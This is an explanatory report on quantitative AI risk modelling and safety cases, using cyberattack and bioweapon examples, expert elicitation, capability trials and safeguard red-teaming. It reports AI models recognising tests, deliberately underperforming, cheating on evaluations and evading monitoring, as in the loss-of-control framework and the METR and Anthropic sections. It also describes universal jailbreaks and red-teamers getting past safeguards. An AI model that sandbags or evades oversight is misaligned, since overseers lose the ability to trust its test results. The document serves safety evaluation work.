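Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.001 catastrophes a year, or one in a thousand years. The developer first chooses a scenario in which ten criminal groups a year try to cause a blackout by hacking a power company, and one blackout in ten lasts long enough to be catastrophic.

The developer then splits the attack into steps and uses past records or expert judgement to estimate each one with and without the model's help.

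| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the office network | 10% | 20% |
| Moving from there to the control systems | 10% | 15% |
| Causing a blackout before staff can respond | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance that an attack succeeds** | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Attacks per year | 10 | 12 |
| Share of blackouts that are catastrophic | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| **Expected catastrophes per year** | 0.001 | 0.0036 |

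Each of the first three percentages applies only to groups that have completed the previous step, so the developer can multiply them. The model adds 0.0026 catastrophes a year, more than two and a half times the regulator's limit.

To find the capability threshold, the developer works backwards. The total may rise from 0.001 to at most 0.002. If twelve groups attack, the highest permitted chance of success, p, is given by

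12 × p × 1/10 = 0.002, so p ≈ 0.17%

The capability threshold is therefore the level of help at which an attack's chance of success reaches about 0.17%. No test of the model measures that chance directly, so the developer has to decide which test score corresponds to it. Suppose experts think a model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks would raise the chance to 0.14%, and one that solves 60% would raise it to 0.20%. Drawing a straight line between these points gives a threshold score of about 49%.

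The developer can use the same figures to set a target for its safeguards. To release the stronger model, it would have to prevent about 62% of the added risk.

The calculation also shows a weakness of capability thresholds. If the model led 20 groups to attack instead of ten, the total would reach 0.002 even if no single attack became more likely to succeed, and a test of hacking skill would not detect the increase.

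Power companies are also only one possible target. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* counts 560 combinations of attacker, target and method in cybersecurity alone, and recommends modelling a representative few. The developer must then decide how much of the limit each scenario may use. If blackouts account for a quarter of the added risk, their share of the limit is 0.00025, and the permitted chance of success falls to 0.104%, barely above what attackers can achieve without the model.

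### Event trees and Bayesian networks

The steps in the example form an event tree, a diagram that starts with an event such as an attempted attack and branches into success and failure at each step. The fault trees that aircraft engineers draw work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the first large-scale study to use both was a 1975 American analysis of reactor safety.

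Attackers may have more than one way to complete a step. Suppose a group has a 6% chance of getting into the office network by tricking an employee and a 4% chance of getting in through a software flaw. If it can try both independently, its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or about 10%. If the first attempt alerts the company and rules out the second, the chance is at most 6%.

Multiplication gives the wrong answer if the analyst overlooks a factor that affects several steps. Suppose one group in ten is highly skilled and has a 55% chance at every step, while the others have a 5% chance. An analyst who asks how often an average group could manage each step will get 10% every time, and will calculate a 0.1% chance of success for the whole attack. The true average is

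1/10 × 0.55³ + 9/10 × 0.05³ ≈ 1.7%

which is 17 times higher, because nearly all the groups that reach the last step are skilled ones.

A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the attackers' skill, and arrows show which variables affect which others. For each node, the analyst supplies the probabilities that apply under each combination of values of the variables that affect it. Software then calculates the remaining probabilities and updates them when the analyst enters new evidence. It can also calculate how likely a cause is, given its effect. In this example, if an attack succeeds, there is a 99% chance that a skilled group carried it out.

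These networks quickly become hard to fill in. A step that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. Partly because of the effort involved, most current AI risk models assume that their estimates are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this assumption as rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

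### Simulation by repeated random draws

The developer in the example is unlikely to know any of its numbers exactly. Suppose the chance of success with the model's help could be 0.15%, 0.3% or 0.6%, and the share of blackouts that are catastrophic could be 1 in 20, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5. The table shows how many catastrophes the model would add per 10,000 years in each case, where the limit is 10.

| Catastrophic share | 0.15% success | 0.3% success | 0.6% success |
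|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4 | 13 | 31 |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 26 | 62 |
| 1 in 5 | 16 | 52 | 124 |

If the nine cases are equally likely, the model has a seven-in-nine chance of exceeding the limit. The average is 37, higher than the middle estimate of 26, because the worst cases are much further above 26 than the best cases are below it.

A real risk model has too many uncertain quantities to list every combination of values, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range that experts consider plausible, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which the risk is above the limit estimates the probability that the AI model exceeds it. SaferAI's researchers take all the values in a run from the same expert, so each run reflects one person's view of the whole attack.

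The nine risk estimates in the table differ by a factor of 31, but the capability threshold varies much less. The permitted chance of success is 0.25% if 1 in 20 blackouts is catastrophic, and 0.125% if 1 in 5 is. This supports the advice of Koessler and colleagues to use limits on harm mainly for setting capability thresholds. But the developer must still decide which test score corresponds to a 0.125% chance of success, and much of the uncertainty is in that decision.

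### A Bayesian network for phishing

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, UC Berkeley, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to make companies' thresholds for cyberattacks more precise. The researchers first reviewed the existing thresholds and found that companies treat them as yes-or-no cut-offs and often don't specify whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert.

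A few companies had used numerical thresholds. The developer Magic set one at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI once suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity at important hacking tasks, but later dropped the figure. The researchers also think companies concentrate too much on spectacular attacks, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, and may miss gradual improvements in common attacks.

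Under their proposal, analysts would break a threshold stated in words into variables, connect them in a network, and estimate the probabilities from model tests, records of attacks and expert opinion. They could treat an expert's estimate as equivalent to a number of real observations. For example, a 10% estimate weighted as 20 observations counts as two successes in 20 attempts. If analysts later record 16 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined figure is 18 in 100, or 18%. The expert's estimate has less influence as the data accumulate.

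The researchers illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. They cite an experiment in which a fully automated system persuaded 54% of recipients to click on a link. Human experts did about as well, while only 12% clicked on links in ordinary phishing messages. In the same study, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

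These two results show why the network needs to include defences. If 1,000 of the automated messages reached their targets, about 540 people would click, but only about 15 would if a filter first removed 97.25% of the messages. The actual number would depend on how many companies had such a filter and how attackers adapted to it.

Jackson and colleagues sketch a network in which an AI model's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. They neither calculated a risk nor asked a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. They acknowledge that there is no standard method for converting test results into probabilities. They also warn that some of the data comes from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

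One suggested way to check a finished network is to compare its results with those of exercises in which testers play the attackers, and to see whether it would have predicted later attacks. Someone would also have to keep revising the network's structure as attackers changed their methods.

### Experts' estimates from benchmark scores

Researchers at SaferAI and other organizations have tried to connect test results to probabilities by asking experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot on one step of an attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In the scenario, a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company and now has to create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

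The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve the five. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task was the hardest their AI model could solve. They had about 15 minutes per task to make an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it.

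Of the 20 experts the researchers invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. On average, the experts thought the models of the time would raise the criminals' chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

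The two groups disagreed sharply, which this range does not show. For the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, while the other's were both 33%. The first group thought a model with such skills would greatly help criminals who lacked them, while the second thought real attacks were much messier than puzzles. One expert in the first group had raised an estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion, so agreement within a group is only weak evidence that its members were right.

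A difference of this size could determine whether a model is over the limit. In the blackout example, the regulator's limit allows an attack's chance of success to rise by a factor of about 1.7. If the model affected only one step, the first group's estimates would imply a factor of 2.2 to 2.4, which is over the limit, while the second group's would imply a factor of 1.3, which is within it.

#### Nine models of cyberattacks

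*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it calculates an expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.

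They estimated the loss without AI from past data, and asked an expert to review each model. They then estimated the loss with two levels of AI: the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve even very hard tasks in Cybench and in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. In both cases, they assumed that attackers could use the AI without safeguards and that defenders did not improve.

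The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, in which criminals lock or steal a small business's data and demand a ransom. Even so, each expert had to make 50 estimates, and then do a second round after a discussion. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

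For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The best models of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical model raised it further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. With the 2025 models, the expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransom attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' estimates, AI tools sometimes hindered skilled attackers. Part of the fall also came from the method, because these estimates had narrower ranges than the original ones, which removed some of the largest possible losses from the average.

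The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the ransom attack against small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones.

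Because of this uncertainty, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Some of the simulated experts' reasoning is also out of date. They thought that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks on large infrastructure, but OpenAI's Astra has since reached the company's Critical level for hacking.

### How well the experts forecast

The best way to test an expert is to compare many of their past estimates with what happened. If events that someone considered 30% likely have happened about 30% of the time, that person's next estimate deserves some trust. Analysts can similarly check flood risk models against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that AI risk models lack this kind of validation because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. For the same reason, the experts in these studies have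 no track record of estimating how likely such catastrophes are.

Researchers have had to rely on weaker tests. In the study of ransom attacks, they checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as people might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

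*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities with false figures and false explanations, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. But the test had only one reviewer, and spotting a planted error is easier than producing an accurate estimate.

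One alternative is to ask superforecasters, people who have predicted other kinds of events unusually well. Some can match specialists on certain questions, but participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* doubted that this would extend to highly technical ones. Using an AI model to simulate experts is much cheaper, but five experts simulated by the same model share its training, so they may all make the same mistake. A more capable model might also give biased answers about the danger from systems like itself.

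Analysts can check parts of a risk model against records. In the blackout example without AI, a hundred attempts over ten years should lead to about ten break-ins to office networks. If there were 40, the first estimate would clearly be wrong. But the risk model predicts only one blackout in a hundred years and one catastrophe in a thousand, so decades of records could not confirm the later estimates.

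### Whether the estimates can support a limit

Critics can reasonably argue that these numbers are too uncertain to support a limit. If two sets of experts disagree by a factor of ten, a developer could pick whichever estimate justifies the threshold it wants. A more detailed risk model may only make a guess look precise. Many specialists at the workshop doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with so little data to support it. Most risk models also cover only some of the ways a harm could happen, so they tend to underestimate the total.

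The usual reply is that capability thresholds depend on the same guesses. Suppose a company in the blackout example decides, without any calculation, to act only when a model raises an attack's chance of success to 0.3%. With twelve attacks a year, it would be accepting 26 additional catastrophes in 10,000 years. The company has implicitly assumed how many people will attack and how much damage they will do, but nobody outside it can see or challenge those assumptions.

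Written estimates also help people identify what they disagree about. The two groups in Murray and colleagues' pilot differed over whether hacking puzzles resemble real attacks. Researchers can investigate that, for example by measuring how much better people perform realistic tasks with a model's help, and they would learn much more from doing so than from arguing about whether the help was "meaningful".

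This reply is a good argument for writing the guesses down, but it doesn't make them accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on what the developer wants to do with them. Two risk models may give damage estimates that differ tenfold and still imply that the same safeguard would prevent most of the damage, and the developer can act on that. To set a capability threshold, it can use the pessimistic end of the plausible range, such as the 0.125% chance of success in the example. A claim that a particular model adds less than 0.001 catastrophes a year requires much better evidence than any of these studies provides.

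*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models lead to similar thresholds, the result is more credible, though the models could still share a mistake. If the thresholds differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter most.

### Harms that are difficult to model

Cyberattacks are among the easier risks to model, because analysts have records of past attacks and a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, MITRE ATT&CK. They have no equivalent catalogue for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. Even in cybersecurity, they can't easily estimate the risk from a kind of attack that nobody has tried, because the starting number of attempts is zero and any percentage increase leaves it at zero.

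*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes loss of control as one of the hardest AI risks to analyse concretely. There are no past catastrophes to count, and nobody knows all the steps that could lead to one. Most earlier work measured warning signs separately, which left it unclear how to combine them into an overall risk. To address this, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the problem into a misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and breaks these down into 13 aspects that researchers can test. The paper argues that this framework can help predict loss of control.

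Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions could badly understate the risk if the conditions are correlated. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system has a misaligned motive, a 10% chance that it could do great harm and a 10% chance that it could evade monitoring. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. But if systems with such motives are also the most capable and use their abilities to avoid detection, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

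*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* instead applies three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering, to an AI agent that writes code inside an AI company. It examines how people could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The analysis found dangerous situations that companies' current frameworks do not address. A company can start to fix such problems even if it can't estimate how likely they are.

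Gradual social damage fits SaferAI's method poorly for a different reason. If AI slowly disrupts the labour market, there are no individual attacks to count as successes or failures. The effects build up over years and depend on how employers, workers and governments respond to each other. SaferAI does not claim that the method works for such harms. A regulator could still track unemployment or wages, but it would have no comparable way to calculate how capable a model could become before it did too much damage.

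## Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do enough to cause the harm, even without safeguards. In the blackout example, the developer set its capability threshold at a score of about 49% on a set of hacking tasks. If a new model solves only 30% of them, the developer can argue that the model adds less risk than the limit allows, whoever uses it. This argument from inability would hold even if someone stole the model and removed its safeguards. It has four premises:

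1. The tests cover the steps that matter in an attack.
2. The model showed its full ability in the tests.
3. Real users could not get much more out of the model than the testers did.
4. The result will still hold when the developer next tests the model.

If a developer is 90% confident in each of the four premises and treats them as independent, it can be only about 66% confident that all of them are true.

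### The steps that the tests must cover

Showing that the model is useless for one essential step of an attack is enough only if attackers can't complete that step by themselves. In the blackout example, the model tripled an attack's chance of success even though it gave no help with the last step.

The developer must also anticipate the right kinds of attack. According to Ziosi and colleagues, methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for frontier models. Anthropic's current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers only models that could replace scarce human experts. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

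### Four kinds of evidence

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test, and they are most useful for weak models, because a model that can't answer questions about basic laboratory technique is unlikely to guide anyone through making a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. The best models no longer get low scores in virology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of practical virology problems on which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialities.

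In practical tasks, the model has to do the work itself, for example by finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. Failing a task that is easier than a real attack is good evidence that the model cannot carry out the attack. Success is weaker evidence of danger, because the tasks usually have a clear goal and no defenders who respond.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up a promising answer, so they may find abilities that a fixed test would miss. But if they find nothing, the developer learns only that this team failed. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of discovering a particular way to get dangerous help. A team of 20 experts working independently would miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), but at least one of 200 attackers would almost certainly find it.

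A controlled trial measures how much better people perform with the model. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, then compare the results. Trials are slow and expensive. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they choose safer tasks that require similar skills.

### Two trials in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants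 the methods or told them which materials to use.

The main outcome was whether people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without them.

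A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need four times as many people, or about 320 in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

Other results suggested that the models helped. People who could use them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In the blackout example, the regulator's limit allowed an attack's chance of success to rise by a factor of about 1.7. That factor lies within the interval, so a trial with this result could not show whether a model was above or below such a limit.

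Zhang and colleagues tested a similar generation of models on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts without models.

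The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Much of the evidence also comes from very few people. Ten participants did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between working with and without models.

The models helped novices much more with tasks at the computer than with laboratory work, perhaps because the novices still lacked the practical skills to use the advice. A developer that relied on question sets alone could therefore overestimate how much a model would help someone make a weapon. But both trials used models from mid-2025, so they can't show what novices could do with the models available in December 2026.

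### Weak elicitation and later gains

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the best available answers. In the laboratory trial, participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. More skilled users might have got better help from the same models, so a trial with novices may underestimate the danger from trained attackers.

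Developers can make the same mistake in their own tests. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier model's abilities depend partly on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. If a user adds software that lets the model run and correct its own code, the model may perform better than it did in the developer's tests.

Extra computation can have a similar effect. Suppose the model in the blackout example has a 30% chance of solving each hacking task. If attackers can run it twice on every task and recognise a correct solution, their chance is

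1 − 0.7² = 51%

which is above the 49% threshold, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The developer therefore has to allow as many attempts in its tests as a determined attacker could afford, and to set the threshold on the same basis.

### Saturated tests

Once models can solve nearly everything in a test, the test is saturated and can't show how far a model is from a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had this problem with its measure of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

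In January, METR (2026) more than doubled its number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Even the expanded collection soon became too easy. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer with a capability threshold of 40 hours could not have ruled out that the model had crossed it, even though the best estimate was well below 40.

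When a test is nearly saturated, the result also depends more on how analysts treat the data. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a statistical mistake, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) showed that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move the models' time horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's tests are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how close a particular model is to a limit.

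Harder tests take a lot of specialist time to make. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work. Anthropic has run short of hard tests for AI research, as its best task-based ones are saturated. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company is now less confident in its "low" rating for the risk from automated research.

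### Models that recognise a test or underperform

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. To check for this, Anthropic uses tools that reveal some of what happens inside the model during simulated situations. An investigator reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a choice it made.

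Claude Mythos 5.2 received such a score on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, forum user cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

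Those transcripts come from behaviour audits, where a model that recognises the test might act better than usual. In a capability test, such a model might instead perform worse than it can. It could do this deliberately, for example if it expected its developer to restrict it after a high score.

METR checked for deliberate underperformance when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, the text the model writes while it works on a problem, because a model that planned to fail might reveal the plan there. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. It also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

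Reading the model's reasoning works only if the model can't plan to fail without writing the plan down. To show this, the developer needs another argument from inability, based on tests the model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic claims in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, as part of a larger argument about misalignment. It lists among the limitations the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes. Mowshowitz expects developers to catch conscious underperformance over time, but is less confident that they would notice a model that just lacked the motivation to do a task well.

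### How long a result lasts

A test result applies to one version of a model at one time. METR (2026) evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial in February 2026, six months after the last session.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest report on public models, finds that the time horizon of leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it triples in less than six months. If a developer tests only twice a year and its best model has a time horizon a third of the threshold, the next model could cross the threshold before it is tested.

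The pace of progress can also change between tests. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A developer that chose to test every six months at the old pace would now have to test every three months to keep the same amount of progress between tests, or every two months if the pace has tripled.

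### Where the argument still works

Of the main dangerous capabilities that developers test for, fully automated AI research is the one for which the case that models lack the capability is strongest, but the evidence is getting harder to collect. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week when the answers can be checked.

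The remaining evidence of inability comes mostly from work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier the best models were "clearly below the bar".

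METR has only a few such tasks, so it can't predict well how quickly models will improve at them. Faisal reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers, called tasks of this kind "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A developer that wants to show its model can't automate research therefore has to rely on the abilities that are hardest to measure.

Internal company data also suggests that models are less capable in ordinary work than in tests. Faisal describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, based on figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This gap supports the argument from inability for automated research, which includes many messy tasks. It is less reassuring about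 cyberattacks, because attackers can choose tasks that models do well.

METR thinks Mythos 5.2 probably cannot fully automate AI research, but is uncertain. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, that the model remained well below the company's researchers and engineers.

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic no longer argues that its best models lack the dangerous capability. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial can't show whether this judgment is correct, because it used much older models. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold, but "with some uncertainty".

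Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. OpenAI can't argue that Astra lacks dangerous cybersecurity capabilities either, because the model is at OpenAI's Critical level.

For known weapons and cyberattacks, the case for releasing these models now depends on safeguards and restricted access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone because it has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations that want to use Mythos 5.2 for work in those fields must apply for access.

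## Showing that safeguards work and failures are rare

Once a model is capable enough to help with a serious attack, its developer has to show that safeguards keep the risk below the limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a control safety case, as opposed to one based on the model's inability to help. In the earlier example with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the developer could release its model only because it estimated that the safeguards would prevent nine attacks in ten. Testers can gather evidence for this kind of estimate by trying to break the safeguards, but showing that safeguards fail less than once in a million attempts is much harder.

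### What the safeguards have to cover

Developers combine several safeguards, an approach that OpenAI calls "defense in depth". They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check users' requests and the model's answers, and block anything dangerous. Developers also reserve some versions for approved users and ban accounts that keep asking for forbidden help. Finally, they protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy of it.

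Safeguards work only where the developer has switched them on. In August 2026 Constantin reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Few of the contractors were likely to be planning an attack, so the gap may have added little risk. But even the most thorough test of the classifiers would not have revealed the gap. A developer therefore also needs records of which traffic each safeguard covers.

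Evidence on account enforcement usually covers only the users who were caught. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Cases like this show that enforcement catches some people, but to calculate the residual risk, the developer also needs to know how many it misses. Catching ten dangerous users leaves far more risk if there were 100 of them than if there were 11.

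Theft of the weights would bypass every other safeguard, because the thief could run the model elsewhere and train it to stop refusing. In the earlier example, the model without safeguards had a 5 in 10,000 yearly chance of leading to a catastrophe. Suppose filters and account checks prevented 99% of this, leaving 0.05 in 10,000. If there was also a 10% yearly chance that someone would steal and publish the weights, theft would add about 0.5 in 10,000, ten times as much as the attacks that got past those safeguards. Better filters would then hardly reduce the total. A year without a known theft is weak evidence that the chance is low, since even at 10% a year, most years would pass without one.

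### From red-team hours to expected deaths

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use red-team results to estimate residual risk. The developer wants to show that its model's help to novices adds less expected harm than a threshold allows. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

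Specialists write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need the model to fulfil. Members of a red team then try to get useful answers, and the developer records how long each member takes. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The developer adds a time penalty for every ban a member would have received, rather than banning their accounts, because bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. A separate team estimates this penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

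The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. In simplified form,

p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

where t is the time a novice would spend on an attack with the unprotected model, E is the extra time needed to evade the safeguards, and p is the chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Safeguards add two months to the time a novice needs to get the model's help with one month of work, so three months with the protected model gets the novice only as far as one month with the unprotected model. Getting help with three months of work takes nine extra months, because the easiest weaknesses run out.

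| When the novice gives up | Share of novices | Success without a model | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| After 3 months | 30% | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| After 12 months | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| **Average** | | 0.01% | 0.86% | 0.13% |

The unprotected model adds 0.85 percentage points to the average chance of success, or 85 expected deaths a year (10 × 0.0085 × 1,000). The protected model adds 0.12 points, or 12 deaths. If the limit is 20 expected deaths a year, the developer can release the model with its safeguards.

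Most of the remaining risk comes from the one novice in ten who persists for a year. If two in ten were that patient and only two in ten gave up after three months, the protected model would add 20 deaths and reach the limit. A red team can't measure the patience of real attackers, so the developer has to ask experts to estimate it, along with the number of attacks and the damage. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a helpful AI model might encourage more people to try. They propose compensating with pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

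The estimate can also become outdated overnight if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden request. The extra time would then shrink to almost nothing, and the expected deaths in the example would rise from 12 a year towards 85. The rise would be gradual because novices would still have to do the work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the threshold three months after such a jailbreak appeared. A developer that kept red-teaming after release, and could repair its safeguards or restrict access within a month, would stay below the limit.

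A month would be far too slow if an attacker could do great damage within days or with only a few requests, and the researchers leave such cases unresolved. Their argument also covers only novices, so it would not apply to the scientists whom Anthropic blocked.

### Anthropic's automated red team

A red team's failure to break the safeguards is useful evidence only if the team is about as capable as the attackers. Anthropic runs bug bounties that pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method that would do at least as well as all the bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October with an automated system.

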